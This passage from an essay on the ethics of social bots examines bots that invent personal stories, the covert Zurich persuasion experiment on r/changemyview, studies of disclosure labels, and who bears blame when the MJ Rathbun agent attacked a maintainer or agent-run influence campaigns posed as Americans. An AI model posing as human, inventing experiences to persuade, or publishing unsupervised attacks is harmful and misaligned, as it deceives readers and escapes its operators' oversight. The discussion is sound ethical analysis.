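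Haeg also considers what would happen if everybody did this. He imagines two candidates with one million and five million online supporters, with each supporter running 100 bots. He estimates that there would be about 300 million accounts, but the correct figure is just over 600 million. He expects platforms and users to block most of the bots, and hopes the rest will expose people to opinions they would not otherwise encounter. But it is at least as likely that people would stop believing anyone they met online was real.

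The defence also depends on the bots being scripted. An owner who has written every post can vouch for every sentence. If the owner instead tells a language model to argue for lower rents, the model may open a post with "As a nurse with two children". The owner believes in lower rents but isn't a nurse, so the post contains a falsehood the owner never intended. Haeg leaves more autonomous bots for a separate examination.

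### Judging by the effect, the signal or the design

Some robot ethicists argue that deception does not require intention, and they focus on the person deceived. People with dementia sometimes come to believe that a toy doll is a real baby, although the manufacturer made it for children to play with. Their belief is as false as if somebody had planned it. On this view, the gardener bot deceived its reader, and whether that was wrong depends on the harm it did, such as leading the reader to confide in the bot or follow bad advice. One objection is that this makes deception very common, since even a shop-window dummy deceives anyone who briefly takes it for a person. Supporters of the view can accept this because they do not think all deception is wrong.

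Danaher takes a position in between. He writes about robots with bodies, but his account also applies to text. A robot deceives when it uses a signal in a way that violates people's expectations of that signal and serves an ulterior end, either its own or somebody else's. Nobody has to intend the particular falsehood. People expect that someone who mentions their divorce has been divorced, so the gardener's reply violates an expectation. If a seed company runs the bot to sell bulbs, the story serves the company and is deceptive, but it may not be if a hobbyist runs the bot for fun. It is a little odd that the same sentence should change its status, but the condition draws attention to who gains.

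Danaher sorts deceptive signals by what they are about:

- **External state deception** is about the world, as when a medical robot misleads patients about their health to sell them treatment.
- **Superficial state deception** suggests a capacity or inner state that the robot lacks.
- **Hidden state deception** conceals one that it has, as when a robot turns its eyes away while a concealed camera keeps recording.

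He regards the concealed camera as a form of betrayal, but thinks that a robot's displays of feeling are usually not deceptive. People can judge each other's feelings only by behaviour, so if a robot consistently behaves as though it cares, people have the same kind of evidence as they have about a friend. Painted eyes would not be enough, because the robot would have to act in many other ways as if it could see.

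This argument might defend the bot's claim "I felt the same", but not "after my divorce". A divorce is an event, and consistent behaviour by the bot cannot make it have happened. A language model can also tell one reader that it is divorced and the next that it is happily married, which fails Danaher's own test of consistency.

*Towards A Framework for Levels of Anthropomorphic Deception in Robots and AI* (Babel, Saunderson and Rismani, 2026) focuses on the designer. It grades systems by whether they claim to be humanlike, to have agency (acting independently towards goals) or to have selfhood (a lasting identity with emotions). The replies in the table apply these levels to the gardener.

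| Level | What the system claims | A reply at this level |
|---|---|---|
| 0: none | Nothing human | A bare link to a planting guide |
| 1: transparent | A human manner, with a reminder that it is a machine | "Sorry to hear that. I'm only a bot, but gardening helps many people." |
| 2: implicit | Goals of its own, without correcting what readers infer | "I want to help you through this. Let's plan a flower bed." |
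| 3: explicit | Emotions or a continuing self | "I felt the same after my divorce." |

Babel and colleagues think level 1 should be the standard for most applications. They can imagine level 2 for an exercise coach and level 3 for a system that talks someone out of suicide. A robot vacuum cleaner that says "I love to vacuum!" reaches level 3, but a reminder that it is a robot and cannot love anything can bring it back to level 1.

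Their paper defines deception as a deliberate act but also includes human-likeness that the designer did not intend to be deceptive. They connect the two through a "sin of omission", meaning that designers who treat human-likeness as a pleasant extra have still chosen it and should think about its effects. This argument works well for a robot's face, which somebody had to draw, but less well for a language model, which writes like a person by default and can move from level 1 to level 3 between two replies. The gardener's maker can't keep it at one level and can only make level 3 replies rarer and test how often they still occur. The framework also requires informed consent at every level, preferably through a dialogue with the user, but a bot that replies to strangers on a public feed has no opportunity for that.

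### Error, negligence or deception

A sceptic could reply that these accounts stretch the word "deception" too far, since a stopped clock misleads people but nobody accuses it of deceiving them. On this view, the invented divorce is an error, like a wrong planting depth, and it is negligence if the maker should have foreseen it. This view has a good deal of merit, because calling someone a deceiver is a serious accusation, and failing to test a bot is different from setting out to fool people.

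The choice of label changes very little for the reader who took comfort in the story, but it affects what an investigator has to look for. To establish an error, the investigator only has to compare the post with the facts. To establish negligence, the investigator needs to know what the maker could have foreseen and what precautions were available. Deception in the traditional sense requires evidence of what the maker knew and wanted, such as the instructions or private messages. The label also affects what people can reasonably conclude about the maker, since an error in one post is a reason to check the others, while a deliberate lie is a reason to distrust everything the maker says.

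Whether a bot's falsehoods count as deception can change while it is running. The first invented divorce may surprise its maker, but suppose a reader complains and the maker keeps the bot going because the sad stories attract more replies. The maker still hasn't chosen the next falsehood, but now knows there will be one and wants the replies it will attract. It seems fair to call that deception. An instruction such as "never admit to being a bot" is an even clearer case, because the maker wants people to hold a false belief from the start. Cases where nobody means to mislead anyone do exist, but they are probably most common soon after a bot starts running, before anyone has read its posts.

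### Running the gardener through a procedure

In *Is That Social Bot Behaving Unethically?*, published in Communications of the ACM, Salge and Berente propose judging a bot's act before considering whether its developer is culpable. They check whether the act breaks the law, then whether it involves deception, then whether it violates a strong social norm. They consider an illegal or deceptive act unethical unless there is a good enough justification for it.

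Some places require bots to disclose what they are. If the gardener's reply is legal where it appears, the next question is whether it is deceptive. By Salge and Berente's criteria it is, because they count false assertions and bots that misrepresent themselves as human as deceptive, and don't require intention at this stage.

They allow deception if a higher duty, such as doing good, takes priority over truthfulness. Their example is Big Data Batman, a bot that made people laugh by reposting tweets with "big data" replaced by "Batman". The gardener's lie may have comforted someone, but "many people find that gardening helps" would have offered much the same comfort truthfully, so the justification fails and the lie is unethical. They ask whether a bot violates norms only if it is legal and truthful, as a bot that posts racist remarks can be, so that question doesn't apply to the gardener.

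A developer who knowingly builds a bot to do wrong is culpable, and so is one who does so unknowingly after ignoring the industry's best practices in building and testing it. A developer who did not know but followed good practice deserves "pity and pardon", but should apologise, fix the bot at once and tell other developers what happened. The gardener's maker looks culpably ignorant if they connected the model to an account without testing it on a single unhappy message, but not if they had forbidden invented personal details and found none in several hundred test replies.

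The procedure's main strength is that an act can be wrong without the developer being a liar. This largely resolves the dispute over the word "deception", because intention can be irrelevant to judging the post but still matter in judging the person. Its weakness is that it relies on best practices, which are hard to identify for a technology this new. It also considers only whether the bot's developers are to blame, though an operator or a model developer may have done more to cause the post.

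### Bots as experimental confederates

Social scientists sometimes have a professional reason not to label a bot. Psychologists have long used confederates, people who secretly act on the experimenter's instructions. Solomon Asch had them give wrong answers to see whether others would conform, and Stanley Milgram had them stand on a pavement and look up. In *Bots as Virtual Confederates*, Krafft, Macy and Pentland (2016) proposed using bots as confederates. Bots can work for months among thousands of people, and experimenters can randomly assign their apparent gender, personality or behaviour.

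Participants in such an experiment usually can't consent. Anyone might see a public post, and asking people individually could bother them more than the experiment would. US research rules permit waivers when the risk is minimal and consent is hard to obtain, but 22 per cent of the researchers in a survey that Krafft and colleagues cite thought consent was always necessary.

Krafft and colleagues take a strict view of lying. They consider a bot that expresses love for someone to be lying, because it has no such feeling. So is a bot that copies a person's tweet about an event in that person's life, even though the tweet was true when the person wrote it. A bot that upvotes posts at random is deceptive about its preferences, since it has none. They still do not rule out experiments with such bots, but recommend weighing benefits against harms in each case and perhaps announcing the deception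 on the bot's profile afterwards. They also note that people tend to find leaving out the truth more acceptable than stating a falsehood.

### The Zurich experiment

Researchers at the University of Zurich did both on r/changemyview, a subreddit with almost four million members where people post an opinion and invite others to argue against it. If a comment changes their mind, they award it a "delta". Between November 2024 and March 2025, the researchers had language models write comments there without telling anyone.

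The extended abstract *Can AI Change Your View?* (2025) describes software that filtered out posts that needed recent knowledge, assigned each remaining post at random to one of three conditions, and generated sixteen candidate replies. A language model compared the candidates in pairs until one was left. A semi-automated account posted that reply after an average delay of about 15 minutes.

| Condition | What the model worked from | Comments that earned a delta (%) | 95% interval |
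|---|---|---|---|
| Generic | The post | 17 | 12–23 |
| Personalization | The post, plus the author's inferred gender, age, ethnicity, location and politics | 18 | 13–25 |
| Community aligned | The post, with a model trained on comments that had won deltas | 9 | 5–14 |
| Human baseline | | 3 | 2–3 |

Another model inferred the personal attributes from each author's last 100 posts and comments. Using them made no detectable difference to persuasion, since the first two conditions had nearly identical results. The bots did far better than the average human commenter, though the size of the gap is less certain. The team commented on 1,061 posts but discarded those that were later deleted, which left 478. If people who did not change their minds were more likely to delete their posts, the remaining sample would be unusually easy to persuade. A delta also records a concession in a debate, which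 may not reflect a lasting change of mind.

The Express Tribune's *University researchers run bot experiment on Reddit users without consent* reports more than 1,700 comments, but the archive that the moderators released contains 1,532, from 33 accounts. In *How Far Did They Go?*, Jaidka and Ahmed (2026) used a language model to code that archive and found that 43 per cent of the comments adopted a first-person identity and 65 per cent appealed to personal experience. In one of the milder examples, a bot claimed to "work in tech" and to have met well-informed construction workers. Retraction Watch's *Experiment using AI-generated posts on Reddit draws fire for ethics concerns* (2025) lists some of the worst examples, in which bots posed as a rape victim, a trauma counsellor specialising in abuse, and a Black man opposed to Black Lives Matter.

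The researchers specified the forum, the models, the three conditions and the goal of persuasion, and told at least some of the models not to worry about ethics. The models supplied the particular lives and wrote the comments. Two parts of the design may have encouraged invented experiences, whatever the instructions said about personas. People on r/changemyview often argue from their own lives, so a model trained on their successful comments may learn to do the same, and a true story becomes a false one when a bot tells it. The tournament could have had an even larger effect. If 5 per cent of candidates contain a made-up experience and the judge always prefers those, the chance that the winner of sixteen contains one is

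1 − 0.95¹⁶ ≈ 0.56

A real judge would be less consistent, but picking the most persuasive reply can multiply a rare falsehood without anyone asking for it.

However, a researcher reviewed every comment to make sure that it was not harmful. The models may have invented the rape victim, but a person who knew that no such victim had written the comment approved it. The team also intended readers to think that people were writing the comments, and told the moderators that disclosing the AI "would have rendered the study unfeasible". The experiment is therefore a poor example of deception without intention, but it does show that someone can form the intention to deceive after a model has written the text, when they approve it.

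### The reaction

The researchers told the moderators about the experiment in March 2025, after it had finished, and the moderators told the community on 26 April. The team apologised for breaking the forum's rule against AI-generated comments but argued that the importance of the topic justified it. Casey Fiesler, an information scientist at the University of Colorado, called the experiment "one of the worst violations of research ethics I've ever seen". Sara Gilbert of Cornell University worried that people on the forum would now wonder whether they were arguing with bots. Economists generally forbid deception in their experiments for a similar reason, which is that participants who expect tricks behave differently in later studies.

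A university ethics committee had approved the study. After the moderators complained, the university formally warned the principal investigator but at first declined to stop publication, calling the risks minimal and the insights important. Reddit banned the accounts, and its chief legal officer, Ben Lee, called the experiment "deeply wrong on both a moral and legal level". The university then told 404 Media that the results would not be published (*Reddit Issuing 'Formal Legal Demands' Against Researchers Who Conducted Secret AI Experiment*).

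The moderators pointed out that OpenAI had used a less intrusive method, testing its models' persuasiveness on a downloaded copy of the forum's discussions without posting to anyone. That method can't show how people respond in a live argument, which is why the Zurich team ran its experiment on the forum itself. But the team never asked the moderators whether some version of the live experiment would be acceptable, although the moderators say they are happy to help researchers who approach them first.

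### What a label changes

According to the Zurich team, no user said they suspected that AI had written the comments. If readers can't recognise AI comments themselves, the obvious remedy is to label them. A label should at least stop people from believing they are talking to a person, and it makes a claim like "I am a survivor" much easier to recognise as fiction.

Labelling an account as a bot may also put people off. Krafft and colleagues describe an experiment in which Twitter bots that did not pretend to be human tried to recruit volunteers for activism, using an opening message chosen at random from four wordings. Since none of the bots posed as a person, comparing the wordings could not show how the label affected recruitment.

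*A field experiment of social influence and behavioral contagion with bots* (Oda, Makovi and colleagues, 2026) tested the effect of the bot label itself. The researchers gave small awards to Reddit users from one of two accounts. One account's message began "Hi, Reddit stranger", and the other's began "I'm a bot, beep boop". Each message either praised the recipient's logic, empathy or morals or explained that the post had won a lottery. The experiment covered 2,442 users in nine groups, including a control group that received nothing.

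People were significantly more likely to send a private reply to the apparent human. The awards did not make recipients more active, and those who won a bot's lottery wrote less over the next twelve hours than people who had received nothing. The lottery result could easily be due to chance, because the team made many comparisons and reported them without the statistical correction it had planned.

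Laboratory studies also suggest that people cooperate less readily with a declared machine, though not always. Oda and colleagues cite games in which participants were more likely to pay to punish a free-rider if they thought it was a bot. A 2025 study co-written by Kinga Makovi, one of Oda's co-authors, found that rewards and punishments helped to overcome people's bias against cooperating with partners they assumed to be machines. A January 2026 paper by Nico Mutzner and colleagues, which Oda and colleagues also cite, concluded that cooperation in mixed groups depends on how a partner behaves rather than on whether it is a human or a bot.

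Only some of these losses are reasons against disclosure. Someone who sends no thank-you note to a bot has lost nothing, and the note to the apparent human rested on a false belief. The loss is more serious when people turn down something useful because it is labelled as coming from a bot. Even then, the maker would have to explain why readers should not decide for themselves how much to trust a machine.

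Labelling a bot doesn't remove its influence either. Babel and colleagues describe an experiment in which NAO, a small humanoid robot, advised people on how many jelly beans were in a jar. It either cited its computer vision system or said "it would make me happy if you used my guess". The emotional appeal was significantly more persuasive, although participants could see it came from a robot.

### When a person may be steering the bot

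The label "I'm a bot, beep boop" was true, but it omitted the most important fact about the account, that researchers were using it to study the people who received its awards. Such a label tells readers what is writing to them but not who is behind it or why. It leaves unanswered what Danaher calls the Cyrano question, which is whose motives a robot's signals serve. The name comes from the play in which Cyrano de Bergerac writes love letters for another man.

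The answer matters because operators direct even openly automated accounts to different degrees. Readers who see the word "bot" may assume that nobody chose the message, and so excuse an insult or trust a product recommendation more than they should. Even a true label then helps conceal the operator's role. The label may also be false, as when people posed as agents on Moltbook.

A more useful label would name the operator and the account's purpose, and state whether a person writes or approves the posts. The gardener's label might read "Automated account run by a seed company. Nobody checks the replies, and any personal stories are made up." That would answer the Cyrano question and make clear that the divorce was invented. In Zurich's personalised condition, readers would also have needed to know that a model had inferred their ethnicity and politics from their old posts. Hiding that inference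 is closer to Danaher's concealed camera than to a false display of feeling.

Jaidka and Ahmed conclude that disclosure rules are not enough and that independent auditors should examine how such systems build credibility. Auditors could count how often a bot claims experiences it never had, which no single reader can see. But they would need access to the bot's posts and a way to find out who runs it, and an anonymous operator can withhold their identity as easily as they can omit the disclosure label.

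## Who is morally responsible for what the bot does

If a bot insults someone and nobody chose the insult, there may be nobody to blame for it. Andreas Matthias named this possibility in *The responsibility gap* (2004). A responsibility gap occurs when a machine does harm and no person meets the conditions for being responsible for it. Many philosophers who write about blame and AI now start from this paper, though some do so only to reject it.

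### The argument for a gap

Matthias begins with uncontroversial cases. A person who burns down a house with a candle is responsible, because everyone knows what a candle does. If the candle explodes, the manufacturer is responsible, because candles don't normally explode. For a more complicated machine, the operating manual replaces common knowledge. It lists what the machine will do, which gives operators control over it, and they accept responsibility when they switch it on. Sometimes nobody has control. If a technician on Earth is steering a vehicle on Mars, with radio signals taking 20 minutes to arrive, and loses it in a hole during a sandstorm, nobody is to blame and society bears the loss.

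Nobody can write such a manual for a machine that keeps learning after its release. Matthias imagines an office elevator that adapts to the building's traffic. It leaves an executive waiting on the 34th floor for half an hour, and he misses an important meeting. The manufacturer may be able to prove that waiting times will approach the best possible average. But the elevator has changed its own settings since leaving the factory, so the manufacturer could neither predict nor prevent that wait.

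The argument has five premises:

1. People are responsible for an act only if they knew the particular facts surrounding it and could freely choose among alternatives.
2. Some machines change their own rules while they operate, so neither the manufacturer nor the operator can predict what they will do in a given situation.
3. These machines learn by trial and error, so mistakes are part of how they work.
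4. People often can't supervise them, because the machine has more information than its operator, works too fast or would cost too much to watch.
5. Society can't do without them, since simpler programs can't handle the same tasks.

If all five hold, no one is responsible for some harms, and Matthias thinks it would be unjust to hold someone responsible anyway. He mostly treats moral and legal responsibility together, although the law sometimes makes people pay for damage that was not their fault.

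### How well the argument fits social bots

The premise about learning fits language-model bots only loosely. An agent like MJ Rathbun changes its memory and perhaps its persona file, but the model's trained parameters don't change. But Matthias also considers neural networks unpredictable because nobody can read what a network has stored, so people can only test it and watch what it does. That is true of every language model, whether or not it is still learning.

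Someone can be responsible for the result of a process they can't predict. The makers of the Random Darknet Shopper could not have predicted that it would buy ecstasy tablets, but they had left drugs among the things it could buy. A person who rolls a die to decide which neighbour's window to break can't predict the result either, but is still responsible for the broken window.

The premise about supervision is weaker. Matthias rejects having a human expert check every result because one of his examples, a machine that looks for lung cancer cells, is meant for places that have no expert. That reason seldom applies to social bots. The Zurich researchers reviewed their bots' comments one by one, and where the other bots went unsupervised, it was by choice. Tay posted too fast for anyone to keep up, but Microsoft could have slowed it down. MJ Rathbun's operator was available but told the agent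 not to ask.

Matthias also needs the premise that society can't do without such machines, because otherwise people worried about the gap could leave them switched off. He has in mind machines for planetary exploration, traffic control and medical diagnosis. Wikipedia's anti-vandalism bots might qualify, because volunteers would struggle to check every edit by hand. Society could do without a chatbot with the persona of a nineteen-year-old, or an agent that sends unsolicited code to volunteers.

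Technology and Society's *Recommendations for Future Development of Artificial Agents* (2017) attributes any responsibility gap that might appear to "human decisions to deploy technologies without knowing how they will behave" and to a decision to do without practices that assign responsibility. Someone who releases a bot that might post anything usually meets both of Matthias's conditions for that act, because they know they can't predict the bot and are free not to release it. Matthias wrote that society could give up learning machines, but dismissed this as "not a realistic option". The disagreement therefore depends on how much people need the machine, and they could realistically give up most social bots.

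This reply can be taken too far. Parents also send unpredictable agents into the world, and nobody holds them responsible for everything their grown children do, but grown children can answer for themselves. Suárez-Gonzalo, Mas-Manchón and Guerrero-Solé (2019) point out in *Tay is you* that responsibility depends on agency and rationality, so people can't pass it directly to a bot. When a bot does harm, either some person is responsible or nobody is, and it may be nobody. A maker who took every reasonable precaution and was still unlucky is in much the same position as the technician who lost the Mars vehicle.

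### What an operator can foresee

The knowledge condition is harder to dismiss than the others. If MJ Rathbun's operator has told the truth, they did not know that the agent would attack Scott Shambaugh. But, as with the Shopper and Tay, this kind of act was easier to foresee than this specific attack.

Suppose one session in 10,000 produces a seriously harmful post, and an agent runs 400 sessions a week, as the agents in the Columbia experiment did. The chance of at least one such post in *n* sessions is 1 − 0.9999ⁿ, by the same formula as for the Shopper's random purchases.

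| Agents and running time | Sessions | Chance of at least one harmful post | Average number of harmful posts |
|---|---|---|---|
| One agent, one week | 400 | 3.9% | 0.04 |
| One agent, three months | 5,200 | 40.5% | 0.5 |
| One agent, one year | 20,800 | 87.5% | 2.1 |
| 1,000 agents, one week | 400,000 | Practically certain | 40 |

The operator can't know which session will go wrong, whom the post will hurt or what it will say. But anyone who leaves this agent running for a year should expect it to publish a harmful post, and a company whose model runs a thousand such agents should expect five or six of these posts a day.

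The formula assumes that sessions are independent, which they are not. An agent with memory may return to the same quarrel, and a hostile thread can provoke several bad posts in a row. Such clustering can make a year with any harmful posts less likely, but increase the number of harmful posts in that year. If they come in bursts of five and the long-run average stays the same, the chance that one agent produces any in a year falls to about 34 per cent, but a year with one burst has five.

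In practice, operators don't know how often their agent will produce a harmful post, and a short trial won't reveal it. An agent that produces one in every 10,000 sessions will get through its first week without one about 96 per cent of the time. An agent ten times as dangerous will still do so 67 per cent of the time. A first week without a harmful post therefore gives an operator very little evidence that the agent is safe.

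Matthias rejects this reply in a footnote. He writes that a statistic, such as 97 per cent of elevators running close to their best performance, doesn't rule out errors and so doesn't help to decide who is responsible. He is right that nobody could predict the executive's long wait from it. But a person can be responsible for taking a risk without knowing how it will turn out, like a builder who throws bricks off a roof into a busy street.

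An operator who knows the odds of harm can't plead ignorance, but that knowledge alone doesn't make them blameworthy. A bus company knows that one of its buses will eventually injure somebody, and people accept this because buses are useful and the company trains its drivers and checks its brakes. Whether a bot's operator deserves blame likewise depends on how much good the bot does and what the operator did to make harm less likely. An experiment to see whether an agent can contribute to scientific software may be worth a few bad patches, but it is hard to see how it could be worth public attacks on volunteers, especially when the operator could have read each post first.

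Part of the responsibility gap may remain even so. A person who wrote the attack on Shambaugh would have shown malice, while an operator who let an agent write it showed carelessness. If the agent acted alone, perhaps nobody deserves the blame that a human author of the same words would deserve. The chapter *Moral Responsibility and Autonomous Technologies* argues that autonomous systems don't necessarily create a responsibility gap, and that a gap would not necessarily be a problem. Matthias's own Mars example supports the second claim, since people already live with accidents that have no culprit. The target may care less about blame than about whether anyone will explain the post and take it down.

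### Accepting responsibility without being at fault

Santoni de Sio and Mecacci (2021) distinguish four responsibility gaps. A culpability gap exists when nobody deserves blame. A moral accountability gap exists when people can't explain to others what they did with a system and why, and a public accountability gap exists when officials can't explain this to citizens. An active responsibility gap exists when the people who build or use a system don't see preventing harm as their job. Matthias's argument concerns culpability, so even if it succeeds, somebody can still explain what happened, apologise, delete the post and change the bot.

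The artists behind the Random Darknet Shopper accepted responsibility in this wider sense. Smoljo's reason was that they had executed the code, which would have been true even if they had never thought of drugs. Technology and Society cites a similar rule from the computer scientists Mamdani and Pitt, who wrote that an agent's owner takes responsibility for "all possible behavior" while it acts on the owner's behalf. The owner accepts this responsibility beforehand and doesn't have to approve each action.

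Not every bot maker accepts responsibility for what their bots do. *Bot authoring is not tool building* (Bryson, 2016) describes a talk in which Tony Veale, who makes Twitter bots, insisted that anyone who thought he was responsible for them didn't understand agency. Joanna Bryson, a computer scientist, replied that moral agents are a tiny subset of agents. A program can count as an agent because it acts on its surroundings, but that doesn't mean it can be blamed for what it does. She contrasted Veale with Microsoft, which should have known better than to release Tay as it was but "took ownership of their mistake". This is a little generous, because Microsoft's apology also blamed a coordinated attack by users. Still, the company switched Tay off and apologised within two days of the launch, which is most of what people can reasonably ask after such a mistake.

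Accepting responsibility carries little risk if the harm is small or the person is anonymous. The artists risked prosecution under their own names. MJ Rathbun's operator waited six days, gave no name, and apologised only "if" the experiment had harmed Shambaugh. The operator's statement narrowed the gap in accountability by explaining much of how the agent worked. But it is hard to hold an unknown person to a promise, or to see whether they go on to run another agent.

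### Many hands and the nearest human

In 1996 the philosopher Helen Nissenbaum described four barriers to accountability for computer systems. *Accountability in an Algorithmic Society* (2022), which she co-wrote, applies them to machine learning, and all four turn up around social bots:

- Many hands contribute to a system, so each person can point to the others. MJ Rathbun's behaviour involved an operator, several model developers, the makers of OpenClaw and GitHub.
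- Developers shrug off errors as "bugs" that no software can avoid.
- People blame the computer as if it were a moral actor. "The bot did it" is the simplest example.
- Companies own software without accepting liability for the harm it does.

Matthias's premise that learning machines must make mistakes resembles the excuse about bugs. The premise may well be true of the technology in general, but it is a poor defence of a particular error that an afternoon of testing would have caught, such as Luda's racial slur.

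Sharing responsibility for a harm does not by itself reduce anyone's blame. If four people each carelessly leave a gate open, none of them is less careless because of the other three. The problem of many hands also looks worse than it is when people treat blame like a restaurant bill, with each person's share shrinking as the group grows. A large group can make it harder to find out who did what, and some contributors may have done too little to deserve blame, but the group can just as easily include several responsible people as none.

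However, the public often blames one person. *Moral Crumple Zones* (Elish, 2019) examines how this happens. A car's crumple zone absorbs the force of a crash to protect the driver. In a moral crumple zone, a human operator who had limited control over an automated system takes the blame for its failure, which protects the system.

Elish's main historical example is the partial meltdown at the Three Mile Island nuclear plant on 28 March 1979. A relief valve jammed open and cooling water drained away. The control room had no direct indicator of the water level in the steam generator tank, so the operators inferred it from another tank, which stayed full. They concluded there was too much water and shut off the emergency pumps. Two weeks later, the Los Angeles Times blamed the accident mainly on "human error". Elish doesn't deny that the operators made it worse, but she argues that the headlines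 left out the designers of the control room, the managers who had ignored weeks of trouble with clogged filters, and the regulators who let them.

Jeffry van der Goot, the owner of the Amsterdam text bot, nearly fits this description, because the police questioned him about a threat he had not written. But he could have switched the bot off at any time, so he had more control than the staff at Three Mile Island.

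A company that has a human approve a bot's posts could unintentionally create a moral crumple zone, a person who takes the blame for a system they barely control. Tay sent 95,000 tweets in 16 hours, and reading them at ten seconds each would have taken about 264 hours. An employee assigned to approve them at that pace would have had to pass most of them unread, and would then have been blamed for the worst. Approvers have real control only if they have time to read the posts and the authority to reject them.

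Elish's description doesn't fit MJ Rathbun's operator well. The people she describes lacked information that the system's designers could have given them, while the operator could have read every post before it appeared and chose not to. Blaming the operator is fair, but blaming only the operator would still protect the companies and developers whose products made the attack possible. Matthias seems to have moved toward this view. According to the Irish Times, he argued in 2023 that closing the responsibility gap means tackling companies such as Google and Apple.

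### The parties behind MJ Rathbun

The two conditions, control and knowledge, apply to each party separately.

| Party | What it could control | What it could know |
|---|---|---|
| Operator | The persona file, whether posts needed approval, and whether the agent ran at all | That the agent was answering maintainers unsupervised; later, that people were angry about the attack |
| Model developers | What their models refuse to write, and who has access to them | That models sometimes write abuse; little about this agent, since the operator kept switching providers |
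| OpenClaw's developers | The default files, and whether an agent may edit its own persona | That some operators would give agents a free hand; nothing about this one |
| GitHub | Whether the account could stay, comment and propose code | What the account did on the site, if anyone looked |

The operator bears the most blame under either of the explanations that involve a real agent. If they ordered the attack, they are responsible for it in the ordinary way. If the agent acted alone, they are responsible for letting it publish anything after telling it not to ask. Either way, they are also responsible for the following six days. Before the attack, they may not have known what the agent would write. Once it had reported the reactions, they knew there was a problem, could easily have read the post, and could have stopped the agent with a single command. Instead, they told it to be more professional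 and let it run. Any responsibility gap closed when the agent reported the reactions, because both of Matthias's conditions were then met.

Model developers know almost nothing about any particular post, but they know a lot about the general risk because they see far more sessions than any operator does. If a model will write and publish a personal attack after ordinary encouragement to be bold, without any tricks to get round its training, its developer is partly responsible. The developer could train the model to be more careful when it publishes something itself than when it drafts text for a person who will read it first. Making it refuse to criticise named people would be too broad, since that would also rule out book reviews and most political journalism.

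OpenClaw's developers gave their software away and could not stop a copy running on someone else's machine. But their choices still affected thousands of people who never changed the defaults. One of those choices was to let an agent rewrite its own persona file without permission, which would have taken little effort to change. That choice was unwise however the file came to be written, but it contributed to the attack only if MJ Rathbun made itself more combative, and not if the operator wrote the whole file.

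GitHub is less responsible. It gave the agent an account on the same terms as everyone else and hosted a link to the essay, but nobody can expect a platform to judge every link when it is posted. It becomes more responsible once someone complains, because it then knows about the post and can remove it.

### Proxies, partners and platforms

Some researchers think that asking which person is to blame relies on too narrow a picture of how bots act. Woolley and Howard (2016), in *Political Communication, Computational Propaganda, and Autonomous Agents*, describe political bots as proxies for people who want to sway public opinion. They call bots "scaffolding for human control", but add that this control can be unpredictable even to their builders. A proxy does more than hide its owner, because it does things the owner did not specify, but it still acts on the owner's behalf.

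This describes a bot with a definite job well, but it is less helpful when the bot goes beyond that job. If a human proxy is told to vote for one motion and votes for another, others can blame the proxy. With a bot, either the owner is to blame or no one is, which is Matthias's problem again. MJ Rathbun was its operator's proxy when it fixed bugs. Whether it was still a proxy when it attacked Shambaugh depends on the same missing facts as before.

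Neff and Nagy (2016), in *Talking to Bots*, studied what people said about Tay and argued that its failure can be understood only as a case of "symbiotic agency", in which people and technology act through each other. What users imagined Tay could do affected how they treated it, which in turn affected what it posted. This helps to explain why nobody could have found the offensive tweets by inspecting Tay alone before its release.

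It also draws attention to users, whom Matthias leaves out. His argument covers manufacturers, programmers and operators, but a user who typed "repeat after me" followed by a slur chose the words and knew exactly what Tay would post. There was no responsibility gap for those tweets, because Microsoft was responsible for leaving the command in place and the user was responsible for the slur. But a user can share agency with a bot without sharing the blame. Someone who tells the gardener bot they are unhappy also shapes its reply, but is not responsible for the divorce it invents.

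In *Growing Bot Security*, Guilbeault (2016) places responsibility mainly on platforms. He argues that bots running on fairly basic scripts gained influence because their online surroundings changed. Profile pages let a bot pass for a person with just a photo and a few lines of biography, follower counts encourage people to accept strangers, and short messages are easy to fake. He cites experiments in which networks of bots infiltrated Facebook with a success rate above 80 per cent. He therefore wants platforms to change their interfaces, but notes that they have a financial interest in keeping them as they are.

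Language models have weakened the part of this argument about simple scripts, since a bot can now hold a long conversation without help from a 140-character limit. The part about platforms still holds. An agent on Moltbook visits the site because it is following the platform's own instructions. But everybody uses features like profiles and comment boxes, so they are a better reason to ask a platform to change its design than to blame it for a particular post.

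Henriksen and Wang (2022), in *Hello, Twitter Bot!*, are less interested in blame. Drawing on the philosopher Donna Haraway, they treat responsibility as the ability to respond, which means staying open to whatever one meets before knowing what it is. They had hoped to build something like Tay, but the available tutorials only taught them to make bots with preset triggers, so they built Hello30762308, which replied "hello" to tweets containing #hello. Even this bot soon went in directions they had not intended, and they admit that they were not always good at responding to it.

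Henriksen and Wang's approach describes a duty that the argument about control and knowledge tends to miss. Operators often lack knowledge because they have stopped paying attention, and MJ Rathbun's operator is a clear example. Under this approach, that inattention is a failure of responsibility even before any harm happens. Henriksen and Wang don't offer the approach as a complete ethics of bots, and it would not help Shambaugh decide whom to blame.

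*Social Agency for Artifacts* (Symons and Abumusab, 2024) argues that agency has several dimensions and comes in degrees, rather than starting at a single threshold. A chatbot can respond to social norms and change relationships between people without having the moral standing of an adult human. On this view, we can say that MJ Rathbun acted, in a limited sense, without excusing its operator.

Symons and Abumusab also count damage to institutions and relationships as a harm, which may not amount to an injury to any particular person. One of their examples is an assistant that attends online meetings in a person's place. Each user saves an hour, but if everyone sends one, the people never meet. Social bots can do this kind of harm too. If maintainers stop welcoming unknown contributors because so many are agents, beginners lose a way into open-source software, even though no single operator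 caused the loss. The problem of many hands is most serious in these cases, because each operator may have done too little to deserve blame, and a project or platform has to set a rule for all of them.

### Influence campaigns run by agents

If autonomy were enough to create a responsibility gap, a set of recent influence campaigns should have the widest one so far. *Iran and China Create First-of-Their-Kind Autonomous A.I. Influence Campaigns* (Frenkel, Tan and Volz, 2026), published in the New York Times in September, reports that groups in Iran, China and Israel built agents on freely downloadable Chinese models and released hundreds of them, according to US officials and security researchers. The agents opened fake accounts on Instagram, Facebook, X and TikTok, filled them with false posts about politics and current events, and coordinated their messages. The officials, who spoke anonymously,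 said it was among the first times that agents running on Chinese models had handled every stage of a campaign.

*Iran, China use AI to sway social apps* (2026), a reprint of the newspaper's story, describes Iranian agents who posed as ordinary Americans in major cities, spread memes and attacks on the Republican Party, and tagged journalists and politicians. The newspaper's sources called the campaigns crude, but nearly 80,000 people followed these accounts, which were active in the first half of the year. Investigators concluded that the Iranian and Chinese campaigns had state backing and traced two Israeli ones to private companies.

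The people running these campaigns were responsible for the posts, even though they probably could not have predicted a single sentence and may have read very few. Whoever launched the Iranian campaign wanted agents to pose as Americans and post political messages, and the agents did. The operators chose the purpose and left the wording to the agents. In most cases, they had also turned off the safeguards that would normally stop a model from creating fake accounts or manipulating discussions, so they can't claim to be surprised that the agents did these things.

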